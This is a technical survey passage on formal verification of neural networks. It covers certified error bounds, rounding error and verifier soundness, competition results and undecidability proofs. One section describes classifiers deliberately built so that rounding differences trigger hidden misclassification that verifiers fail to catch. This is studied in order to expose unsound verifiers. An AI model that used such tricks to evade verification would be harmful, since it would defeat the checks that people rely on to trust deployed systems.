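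Proving $\varepsilon$ took more time than any other step. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) replaces the general solver with two faster calculations. It approximates $f$ near a point by a linear function with a proved bound on the remainder, then uses linear bound propagation to compare the network with that linear function. For $x^2$ on $[0.4,0.6]$, the linear function is $x-0.25$. Both $x^2$ and the ten-neuron network exceed it by between 0 and 0.01, so they are within 0.01 of each other. Splitting the interval at 0.5 and repeating this on each half lowers the bound to 0.0025, the exact maximum error. The method splits only where necessary, so the accuracy can vary across the region.

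The form of the network also matters. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) adds piecewise constant and smooth nonlinear networks to the ReLU ones. A piecewise constant model is simple because the state moves at a fixed velocity in each region, but it needs 200 pieces to match $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ to within 0.0025, while a piecewise linear model needs ten.

### Certified errors for physics-informed networks

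A partial differential equation relates rates of change in time and in space. The diffusion-sorption equation, for example, describes how a contaminant spreads through groundwater. A physics-informed neural network takes a time and a place and returns the approximate value of the solution there. Substituting the network into the equation leaves a residual, which would be zero everywhere for an exact solution. Training reduces the residual at sampled points.

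*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) bounds the residual over the whole domain. The chain rule expresses a network's derivatives in terms of its weights and the derivatives of its activation function. The paper's method, ∂-CROWN, can therefore put linear bounds on the network's derivatives, much as CROWN does on neurons. It then repeatedly splits the part of the domain where the certified bound is furthest from the sampled values.

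On an existing network for the diffusion-sorption equation, the largest squared residual was 0.0011 at 10,000 random points but 21.09 at a million, so the smaller sample had missed a serious failure. ∂-CROWN proved that the squared residual never exceeds 21.34, which means the larger sample had nearly found the worst case. The proof took about 28 days on a laptop. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the proof took about three days and gave a bound of 0.103, compared with a sampled maximum of 0.018.

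A small residual does not by itself guarantee a small error in the solution. For an ordinary differential equation, the bound from the previous subsection limits that error. A network $u(t)$ with $|u'-f(u)|\le\varepsilon$ is a trajectory of $x'=f(x)+d$ with $|d|\le\varepsilon$, so its error is at most $(\varepsilon/L)(e^{Lt}-1)$ if it starts at the right value. Partial differential equations need their own stability estimates, and some have more than one solution, so Eiras and colleagues offer no formal guarantee about the solution. However, they found that the residual and the solution error were correlated during training for Burgers' equation.

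*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this missing step. It first compares the network's predictions with the solution of a finite system of equations, such as one on a grid. If that system is linear, the error at any point is a weighted sum of the residuals, and solving a second linear system gives the weights. A separate term accounts for the difference between the finite system and the continuous equation.

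### Systems known only from data

All of these proofs need a formula for $f$. For a physical system, engineers have measurements, and even perfect ones bound the error only at the states where they were taken. To extend the bound to other states, one has to assume something about $f$. If the model's error is at most $\varepsilon_0$ at every measured state, and some measured state lies within a distance $\rho$ of $x$, then

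$$|f(x)-N(x)|\le\varepsilon_0+(L_f+L_N)\,\rho,$$

where $L_f$ and $L_N$ are the Lipschitz constants of the real system and the network. A verifier can bound $L_N$. But $L_f$ is an assumption about the world, which measurements can refute and never confirm, because $f$ could change abruptly between any two of them.

Even with this assumption, the measurements have to be dense. If both constants are 1 and every state is within 0.005 of a measured one, the sampling adds 0.01 to the error bound. That takes 100 measurements for one coordinate between 0 and 1, and a trillion for six such coordinates if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The bound also assumes that the measurements include every relevant coordinate and that the system does not change afterwards. A drone, for example, changes as its motors wear. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI that rely on a model of the world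 have the same problem.

### Learned dynamics where there are no data

The equation $x'=x-x^3$ illustrates what can go wrong in regions that the data never reach. States that start above 0 stay there, so an experimenter who starts every run at a positive state will never see a negative one. For any number $c$, the model

$$x'=x-x^3\ \text{ if }x\ge0,\qquad x'=x-cx^3\ \text{ if }x<0$$

fits such data perfectly, and its right-hand side has a continuous derivative. With $c=4$, the model has a rest point at −0.5. A verifier could correctly prove that the model never goes below −0.6 from a start at −0.1, but the real system would go to −1.

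*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves a general theorem of this kind. It concerns systems with several attractors, which are sets where trajectories settle, such as rest points or repeating cycles. An attractor's basin is its region of attraction. The theorem assumes that the data come from only some of the basins, that the model can be any vector field with a continuous derivative, and that no single trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every state in the unobserved part. Then infinitely many models reproduce the observed basins perfectly but have an error above some fixed positive amount in the others. This holds for any amount of data from the observed basins and any training loss function.

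The theorem proves that bad models exist but not that training produces them, so experiments are needed to test whether it does. Göring and colleagues trained three leading kinds of model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin of the Duffing oscillator, which has two stable rest points. All three kinds failed to reproduce the other basin. More data from the first basin did not help, although the same architectures could learn the whole system when the data covered both basins.

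They also took 20 recurrent networks that already reproduced both basins and retrained them on data from only one. The error on the other basin rose about twentyfold, so training on one basin can destroy correct behavior elsewhere even when the model starts out correct. One likely cause is that networks with the usual small random weights begin with a single rest point. Another is that the correct models were not minima of the training loss, so the optimizer could move away from them.

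The method can work if we have prior knowledge about $f$. Göring and colleagues prove that if $f$ is a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients, a single trajectory from one basin can determine the system everywhere, provided that the trajectory does not satisfy certain algebraic equations. For example, if we know that $x'=ax+bx^3$, data from positive states are enough to find $a=1$ and $b=-1$. But the list of functions has to be right. Without the cubic term, the method could not recover the Duffing oscillator. Extra functions can also make the method fail. If we add $|x|^3$ to the list in the example above, the data no longer determine the coefficients, because $|x|^3$ and $x^3$ are equal at every observed state. Göring and colleagues expect that for systems such as the climate or the brain, nobody will know the right list. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical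 Systems Reconstruction* (2026) returns to the problem.

### Accurate networks that no algorithm can find

Even a known formula and unlimited data may not be enough to compute a good network. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) prove this in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* for inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from a scan. The scanner produces measurements $y=Ax$ of an unknown image $x$, with fewer measurements than unknowns, so many images fit. A standard remedy is to choose the image that minimises a combination of the misfit $|Ax-y|$ and the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $x$, which favours images with few nonzero entries. The network must map $y$ to a minimiser.

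The problem of minimising $|x_1|+|x_2|$ subject to $ax_1+x_2=1$, for some $a$ close to 1, shows how an algorithm can fail. The solution is $(1/a,\,0)$ if $a>1$ and $(0,1)$ if $a<1$. If $a=1$, every point on the segment between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is a solution. For each $a$, a network that always outputs the same correct solution is accurate and perfectly stable.

Now suppose an algorithm can request any finite number of digits of $a$ but never receives the exact number. When $a=1$, it must stop after finitely many digits and output some point. Those digits are also consistent with values of $a$ slightly above and slightly below 1, where the correct answers are about 1.4 apart, so the output is wrong by about 0.7 or more for at least one of them. Choosing an end of the segment at random gives a nearly correct answer half the time, and no algorithm can guarantee a better chance. If the constraint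 is $ax_1+x_2=s$ for a small number $s$, all these distances shrink in proportion, so the algorithm fails only when the answer must be accurate to more than a certain number of digits.

The theorem is more detailed. An output is correct to $K$ digits if it lies within $10^{-K}$ of a minimiser. For every $K\ge3$ and every positive whole number $M$, there is a class of problems for which accurate networks exist but the following hold together:

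- No algorithm can produce a network correct to $K$ digits for every problem in the class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above ½.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-1$ digits, but any algorithm that does so needs arbitrarily large amounts of training data for some problems.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-2$ digits from only $M$ training samples.

The problems in the class are also well-conditioned, with condition numbers (standard measures of sensitivity to small changes) of at most 1. The preprint version, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, adds that the result holds even for imaginary machines that could decide whether any program eventually stops, which no real computer can do. In the two-variable example, too, the obstacle is a lack of information, so more computing power would not help.

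In *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook describes a test with 19 measurements, 20 unknowns and 8,000 training samples. For $K=1$, 3 and 6, two types of network had errors between $1.5 \times 10^{-K}$ and $3 \times 10^{-K}$. More precise inputs did not reduce the errors. Both types were accurate to $K-1$ digits but not $K$, as the theorem predicts.

These classes are constructed to defeat algorithms, so the theorem doesn't show that a given scanner belongs to one. Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions under which an algorithm succeeds. Roughly, two different images with few nonzero entries must never produce almost the same measurements. The two-variable example violates this, since $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give the same measurement when $a=1$. When the condition holds, their algorithm builds a network whose error falls exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level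 set by the noise and by how close the image is to having few nonzero entries. Suitable random sampling patterns of the kind used in magnetic resonance imaging satisfy the condition with high probability.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related theorem for classifiers. On many simple problems, training a ReLU network of fixed architecture produces an inaccurate or unstable one, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (2026) concludes that networks can solve an inverse problem to arbitrary precision only if it is conditionally well-posed, which roughly means that the solution is unique and stable when the candidates are restricted to a suitable set. The condition for scanners has a similar purpose and is also an assumption about the images.

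Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, prove a version for inputs that a computer can calculate to any precision. They note that both results concern particular ways of solving inverse problems by minimisation, and that an entirely new approach might avoid the barrier, though they think this highly unlikely. They also cite a proof that the barrier disappears for an idealised machine that receives exact real numbers and calculates with them exactly.

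## Rounding error and faulty verifiers

Computers round numbers, so a property proved for a network may not hold for the running program, even when the model is perfect. Verifiers are programs too and can contain bugs.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Most programs use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. The common 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits, so it can represent only even whole numbers between $2^{53}$ (about $9\times10^{15}$) and $2^{54}$.

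Suppose a program computes $2^{53}+1+1$. If it adds from the left, $2^{53}+1$ lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule for ties gives $2^{53}$. The second 1 disappears in the same way. If the program adds the ones first, it gets 2, and $2^{53}+2$ is representable:

$$(2^{53}+1)+1=2^{53},\qquad 2^{53}+(1+1)=2^{53}+2.$$

The relative difference is tiny, but if the next step subtracts $2^{53}$, the program returns 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Formats with fewer digits have the same problem at much smaller numbers. Adding 1 has no effect on 16,777,216 in the 32-bit format, on 2,048 in the 16-bit format, or on 256 in bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in machine learning.

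Neural networks mostly compute long sums. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs that the program processes at once. A GPU divides a sum among many processors and may combine their results in a different order on each run. Rounding error depends on this order, so the same weights and input can give different outputs, sometimes even on the same machine.

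### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can return.

Careful verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so their own rounding cannot exclude the exact value. Such a verifier gets the interval $[2^{53},\,2^{53}+4]$ if it adds $2^{53}+1+1$ from the left, and this interval contains both of the results above. If it adds the ones first, nothing needs rounding and it gets the single number $2^{53}+2$. This is the exact sum, but it excludes $2^{53}$, which is what a program that adds from the left returns. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would exclude the program's result too.

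Szász and colleagues prove that if a deployment environment allows every order of addition, then for some inputs and some order, interval analysis in that order misses an output that the program can return. If the program always adds in one known order, interval analysis is practically sound as long as it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown or can vary, the verifier would have to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

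A loose bound that covers every order is easy to compute, however. Let $u$ be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is $2^{-53}$ in the 64-bit format. A textbook result states that the computed sum of $n$ numbers differs from the exact sum by at most

$$\frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|,$$

whatever the order, provided that $(n-1)u<1$, nothing overflows and the program rounds to the nearest number in one format. For $2^{53}+1+1$, this allows an error of slightly more than 2, enough to cover both results. The bound is much less useful in low precision. For a sum of 784 terms, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, the fraction in front is about 0.00005 in the 32-bit format and 0.6 in the 16-bit format. In bfloat16, the condition on $n$ fails and there is no bound at all.

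### Networks built to exploit the difference

Two papers from 2021 had already used rounding against verifiers. Dániel Zombori and others built a network to exploit numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver inside a verifier. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard looked for inputs that a complete verifier would certify up to a distance just short of the decision boundary. Rounding error was then enough to make the network misclassify some input within that distance. According to Szász and colleagues, this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

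Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST classifier so that its behavior depends on how its computing environment rounds numbers. In some environments it classifies 98.11% of test images correctly. In others it is designed to give wrong answers, and its accuracy falls to 0.11%. One such network, running on a GPU in the PyTorch library, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. On a CPU with another library, the two accuracies were swapped.

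They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images. The verifiers included MIPVerify (which uses mixed-integer programming), DeepZ (which uses zonotopes) and programs based on β-CROWN. A configuration passed if it certified none of the images as robust.

| What triggers the hidden behavior | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest case | 10 of 10 |
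| Order of addition, harder case | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest case | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues conclude that no current verifier they know of is practically sound. Their result for precision is the most worrying, because switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers is common and they observed the bad behavior directly. The network for the hardest case never showed the bad behavior in the eight environments they tried. That network still shows that the verifiers do not cover every possible order of operations, but triggering the bad behavior may require an order that real systems rarely use.

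### Networks that nobody has tampered with

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier on ordinary networks. The certifier, by Tobler and others, calculates with exact fractions, and its developers had formally proved their program correct. For an input $x$, let the margin $m(x)$ be the score of the winning class minus that of a competitor. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the margin and certifies $x$ up to distance $\varepsilon$ if

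$$m(x)>L\varepsilon$$

for every competitor. Since $L$ usually overestimates how fast the margin changes near $x$, one might expect this slack to absorb rounding errors.

Murray found that it does not always do so. Murray's search starts from a test image, finds a nearby image with a different label, and uses binary search to locate the point between them where the label changes. It then looks for a certified input $x_0$ and a differently classified input $x_1$ within the certified distance of $x_0$. The search found such pairs in 32-bit models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images. The distances were far too small to matter in practice, and Murray stresses that $x_0$ need not be a natural image. In 16-bit formats, the search more easily found failures at larger distances, some large enough to be meaningful.

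This pattern makes sense because certificates for smaller distances have less slack, while the rounding error does not shrink with distance. If the margin near $x$ actually falls by at most $L'$ per unit of distance, with $L'<L$, the certificate leaves a spare margin of at least $(L-L')\varepsilon$. A rounding error of $E$ can make the certificate false only if $\varepsilon$ is at most about $E/(L-L')$. The largest relative error of a single rounding is 8,192 times as large in the 16-bit format as in the 32-bit format, and 65,536 times as large in bfloat16. A complete verifier has no such slack, so its certificates can fail at any distance if they reach the decision boundary.

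For an ordinary network in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate a conservative certificate at a useful distance. The risk is greater in the 16-bit formats that large models often use, and when the network comes from someone with a reason to want a false certificate, who could deliberately build in a failure that is rare in ordinary networks.

### Including rounding in the proof

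One remedy is to demand a larger margin. Suppose that the computed margin differs from the exact one by at most $E$ at every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the program computes the margin $\hat m(x)$, then

$$\hat m(x)>L\varepsilon+2E$$

is enough to guarantee that the computed margin stays positive throughout that region. One $E$ allows for the error at $x$ and the other for the error at the nearby input.

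Murray derives error bounds for ReLU networks and conditions that rule out overflow. Adjusting certification for these errors excluded the false certificates, and certification remained practical in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Some inputs can no longer be certified, but measuring the margins in higher precision before deployment reduces their number. With these measurements, the method was generally about as precise as ERAN, an established verifier, and many orders of magnitude faster. The theory does not yet cover tanh or the sigmoid, because programs only approximate these functions.

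Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, using about 9,000 lines of code that Claude Code helped to write. The certifier itself is a Python program, which Murray compared with the theory by careful reading, so a programming error could still invalidate its answers.

Proofs about controllers can treat rounding as a disturbance, just as they treat modelling error. Suppose the controller from the section on Lyapunov functions rounds its reading of $x$ to the nearest multiple of $1/256$, so each reading has an error of at most $1/512$. Near the rest point, this error changes $x'$ by at most $1/256$, so the state still approaches the interval from $-1/256$ to $1/256$. In 2025, Samuel Teuber, Debasmita Lohar and Bernhard Beckert published work on safe control under finite precision.

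Quantised networks avoid much of the difficulty by representing weights and neuron values as small whole numbers multiplied by fixed scales. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order unless the result overflows, and the network rounds only when it rescales the result. Szász and colleagues mention such fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification, though they did not test it.

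Quantising a network changes it, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to the quantised version. For example, a weight of 0.33 stored to the nearest multiple of $1/128$ becomes about 0.328. Engineers have to verify the quantised network or bound its difference from the original. An exact verifier for the quantised network needs a whole-number variable for each rounding. With 8-bit numbers, this variable can take up to 256 values, whereas a ReLU neuron has only two states.

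### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result on the regular track.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | All 17 that it entered, including 661 in safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
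| ACT | 10 | Distribution shifts (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, which are very different failures. Anyone can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out, and has since fixed it. SobolBox relies only on sampling when it claims that a specification holds, which may explain its two errors. Ladner and colleagues give no cause for the other errors, so it is unclear how many came from rounding rather than ordinary bugs.

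The counts also exclude any false proof that no other tool refutes with a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 specifications hold and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT's answers may be correct, since the benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples. But on a benchmark of ordinary image classifiers, ACT proved 35 specifications and α,β-CROWN proved 127, so ACT's perfect result on the harder vision transformers is suspicious. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

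A quick test for such bugs is to run the network on sampled inputs and check that the outputs lie within the verifier's bounds. If any output falls outside them, there is an error. ACT includes such a check, but passing it does not prove the bounds correct.

### Deciding whether a counterexample is valid

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs and outputs met the required conditions only to within a small tolerance. If an output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99999, a tolerance of 0.0001 turns a true specification into a false one. One tool could prove the original specification while another received points for a counterexample that was valid only because of the tolerance.

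In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they ran the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the specification exactly, the counterexample was correct, and the organisers could use it to penalise tools that had reported a proof. If the output met the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers could not use it to penalise other tools.

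This protects most correct proofs from borderline counterexamples, but the reference program itself uses finite precision. Suppose a network's exact maximum is $1-10^{-8}$ and the specification requires an output below 1. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is 1, so the reference program could return 1 and refute a specification that holds in exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that answers very close to a boundary can still depend on such details.

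### Benchmarks with planted counterexamples

The organisers can detect more false proofs if they know the answers in advance. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides known answers by training networks to make mistakes at chosen inputs while classifying most other inputs correctly and robustly. The training also aims to prevent quick searches, such as ordinary attacks, from finding these mistakes. The original benchmark has 206 planted counterexamples across 26 networks, including vision transformers and networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, another well-known verifier.

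In the 2025 competition version, every instance had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The 2026 version apparently also included specifications that hold, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60 instances. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, answered all 60 but got one wrong, and would have placed first without that error.

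The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of networks translated from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, so the correct answers are known. The translation is similar to the reduction that proves verification NP-hard. Four tools solved all 100 instances correctly.

A verifier that shows no errors on these benchmarks may still have a bug that affects only an operation or architecture the benchmarks do not contain.

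### Proofs that another program can check

A more general remedy is to have the verifier write out a proof that a separate program can check. For example, a single split on the second neuron was enough to prove that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never exceeds 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1. The written proof derives a contradiction in each case. If $x\le0$, a violation requires $x+1>1$, and adding $0\ge x$ and cancelling $x$ gives $1>1$, which is impossible. If $x\ge0$, a violation requires $(x+1)-x>1$, which simplifies to the same contradiction.

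The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is correct. For larger networks, the proof lists a multiplier for each inequality in each case. By Farkas's lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker can use exact fractions and be much simpler than the verifier. As with Lyapunov functions, it doesn't matter how the verifier found the proof.

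The main drawback is length, because a proof needs an entry for every case the verifier had to consider. Even a small ACAS Xu network can require tens of thousands of splits, and some true specifications probably have no short proof. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, a NeurIPS paper by Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, addresses how to produce and check such proofs. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring competition tools to produce checkable proofs.

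A checked proof of this kind removes the need to trust the verifier, but it still applies only to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. To cover the deployed program, the inequalities must also include bounds on the program's rounding errors.

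## Undecidability in recurrent networks, transformers and differential equations

Even a verifier with exact arithmetic and no bugs cannot settle every question about a network that can run for any number of steps, because such a network can carry out any computer program, and no algorithm can predict what every program will eventually do.

### How a network runs a program

The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite list of internal states. At each step the machine reads the symbol under the head. That symbol and the current state determine what the machine writes, whether and where the head moves, and which state comes next. Such a machine is slow, but it can compute anything that an ordinary computer can.

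A recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine by storing its tape as two strings of bits, split at the head. The first string holds the cells from the head rightwards, and the second holds the cells left of the head, read outwards from it. Each step of the machine only adds or removes bits at the front of these strings. The network stores each string as a single number, using the base-4 code from the section on exact verification, which writes 0 as the digit 1 and 1 as the digit 3.

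Let $\mathrm{clip}(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$, which replaces numbers below 0 with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. If a string has the code $x$, its first bit is

$$b=\mathrm{clip}(4x-2).$$

Removing the first bit $b$ changes the code to $4x-(2b+1)$, and adding a new bit $c$ at the front changes it to $(x+2c+1)/4$. The string 1, 0 has the code $x=13/16$, so $4x-2=1.25$ and the first bit is read as 1. Removing it leaves 1/4, the code for the string 0. Reading a bit always gives 0 or 1, because no code lies between 1/2 and 3/4.

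Take a machine that adds 1 to a binary number written with its lowest digit first. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves right. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and stops. Starting from the string 1, 0, which stands for the number 1, it goes through these states:

| Step | Code of the left string | Code of the right string | Running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (empty) | 13/16 (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 (0) | 1/4 (0) | 1 |
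| 2 | 1/4 (0) | 3/4 (1) | 0 |

The tape now contains 0, 1, which stands for 2.

The network also has to select the right rule. If $s$ is the number in the last column, then $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+b-1)$ is 1 when the machine is running and reads a 1, and 0 otherwise. If the rule for this case would produce the new value $v$, clipped to $[0,1]$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(v+g-1)$ equals $v$ when the rule applies and 0 when it does not. Adding these terms over all the rules gives the correct new value. One pass through a fixed ReLU network therefore performs one step of the machine, and feeding the output back in runs the whole program.

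Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) restates the theorem and notes that the number of neurons and weights stays fixed, however much memory the program uses. The network stores the program's memory in the digits of its state, so it needs numbers with unlimited precision.

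### The halting problem

Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose that a program $H$ could decide this. Then we could write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program $p$ and uses $H$ to find out whether $p$ stops when given its own text. If $p$ would stop, $D$ runs forever, and if $p$ would run forever, $D$ stops. Given its own text, $D$ would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

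No verifier can decide, for every recurrent ReLU network and starting state, whether the network ever reaches a given region. Such a verifier would solve the halting problem, because one could translate any program into a network and ask whether the number in the "Running?" column ever reaches 0. The question is undecidable even for a single network with varying starting states, if that network simulates a universal Turing machine, which runs any program written on its tape.

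If the network reaches the unsafe region from a given state, running it for long enough will reveal the violation. Showing that it never reaches the region requires a proof, because a network that has stayed safe so far might still reach the region later.

Undecidability also implies that in any sound proof system, some safe networks have no proof of safety. If every safe network had one, a program could run a network while searching through all possible proofs. It would eventually either observe a safety violation or find a proof of safety, which would again solve the halting problem. The same reasoning applies to any certificate that a program can check, although a stronger proof system may cover some networks that a weaker one misses.

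### Inputs that encode nothing

So far the network has started from one state that encodes a valid tape. A verifier usually has to check whether any input in a box leads to a violation, and almost none of the points in a box are valid codes. Each digit of a valid code must be 1 or 3 rather than 0 or 2, which excludes half of the remaining numbers, so only about one number in a million starts with 20 valid digits.

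Earlier simulations specified the network's behavior only on valid codes. An invalid input could therefore reach the target region for reasons unrelated to the program, so the answer to the verifier's question would no longer show whether the program stops.

If added ReLU layers convert every input in a box into a valid code, they must convert every input into the same code. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, and a continuous function on a box that produces two different codes also produces every number between them, including numbers in the gaps between valid codes.

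An approximate simulation does not help either, because removing a digit multiplies any error in the code by 4. Thirty removals multiply it by about $10^{18}$. Bournez and colleagues point out that an approximation accurate for $k$ steps needs a precision of about $4^{-k}$, so no single finite network could work this way for an unlimited number of steps.

Their network instead lets invalid inputs in and marks them. It has four coordinates. One holds the left string, one holds the machine's state followed by the right string, and one is for intermediate results. The fourth, as described earlier, flags invalid digits and starts at 0. Before the network reads a digit from a string with code $x$, it sets $y=4x$ and computes

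$$e(y)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-y)+\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac12-\left|y-\tfrac52\right|\right).$$

For $y$ between 0 and 4, $e(y)$ is zero if $y$ lies in $[1,2]$ or $[3,4]$, where the first digit is valid, and positive otherwise. The network then sets the flag to the larger of its old value and $e(y)$. It checks the machine's state in a similar way.

For example, $x=1/8$ is 0.02 in base 4, so its first digit is invalid. Here $y=\tfrac12$ and $e(y)=\tfrac12$, so the flag rises to $\tfrac12$ in the first pass and can never fall. Since the flag must be 0 in the target region, this input cannot count as a violation, whatever the network does afterwards.

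The network checks only the digits that the program reads, so an input can pass with invalid digits elsewhere, but those digits cannot affect the run. If an input reaches the target region with its flag at 0, replacing every unread digit with a 1 gives a valid tape on which the program runs identically. A box of inputs therefore contains a violation exactly when the program accepts some tape that the box allows.

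### How the difficulty grows with the time limit

Bournez and colleagues use this network to classify the problem of deciding whether some input in a given box reaches a given region within $T$ steps, for recurrent ReLU networks of width 4. The classification depends only on the limit on the number of steps.

| Time limit | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| $T$, written as $T$ tally marks | NP-complete |
| $T$, written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
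| None | Undecidable |

How $T$ is written matters because complexity theory measures time against the length of the written question. A limit of a million steps takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits. With tally marks, chaining together one copy of the network per step gives a feedforward network whose size is proportional to the length of the question, so the NP-completeness of verifying a single pass carries over.

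When the limit is written in binary, a short question can describe an exponentially long run. Simulating the run on a fixed input would take exponential time, but here the input is unknown and the part of it that matters may be exponentially long, which is why the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. This version therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP.

Removing the limit gives the halting problem. The main proof of this case by Bournez and colleagues uses a single starting point, for which earlier simulations would have been enough. An appendix extends the proof to a region. The flag matters more in the two cases with a limit, where the difficulty is finding the input.

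The problem is no easier if we ask for an estimate instead of a yes-or-no answer. Bournez and colleagues show that estimating the lowest output over all permitted inputs and steps, to within any error below ¼, is NP-hard if the step limit is written in tally marks, NEXPTIME-hard if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit.

### Transformers that check a record

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot run a program for long in a single pass. It can, however, check a written record of a run, of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) use this ability to check records to prove a result about transformer encoders, which read a whole sequence and give one answer. They show that no algorithm can decide, for every encoder in the class they study, whether it accepts at least one input.

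Many specifications lead to this question. For example, suppose an encoder should accept only messages in which every key is followed by a permitted value. The encoder violates this specification exactly when it accepts a message that breaks the rule.

The record is a triangle of tiles. Each row can represent the tape at one step of the program, and each row is one tile longer than the one before, because the head can reach at most one new cell per step. Fixed rules determine which tiles can be neighbours within a row and between rows. It is undecidable whether any finite triangle obeys the rules, begins with a given tile and ends with another, because such a triangle can describe a run that stops.

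The encoder receives the rows joined in order into one sequence. Its first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position. For example, the fifth tile is the second tile of the third row, and the corresponding tile in the fourth row is the eighth in the sequence. In the third layer, three attention heads retrieve the previous tile, the next tile and the corresponding tile in the next row, and small ReLU networks check the rules. The fourth layer collects the results, and the encoder accepts only if every check succeeded.

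This requires attention heads that can look up an exact position. The encoder uses hard attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. To look up position $p$, a head can give each position $j$ the score

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(p-j)-\mathrm{ReLU}(j-p)=-|p-j|,$$

which is highest at $j=p$.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The input can be of any length.** With a maximum length, the problem is decidable. For encoders at least as expressive as those in the proof, it is NP-complete if the maximum is in tally marks and NEXPTIME-complete if it is in binary, as for recurrent networks with a time limit.
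- **Precision grows with the input.** The number of bits need only grow with the logarithm of the length. The encoder has to represent sums such as $1+2+\dots+i$, and for a million tiles these stay below about $5\times10^{11}$, which fits in 39 bits. If the number of bits is fixed for inputs of every length, the problem becomes decidable.
- **Attention is hard.** Transformers in practice mostly use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Sälzer and colleagues leave that case open.
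- **The encoder receives detailed information about positions.** In the proof, this includes the sum $1+2+\dots+i$ at position $i$. Practical encodings of position are often periodic.

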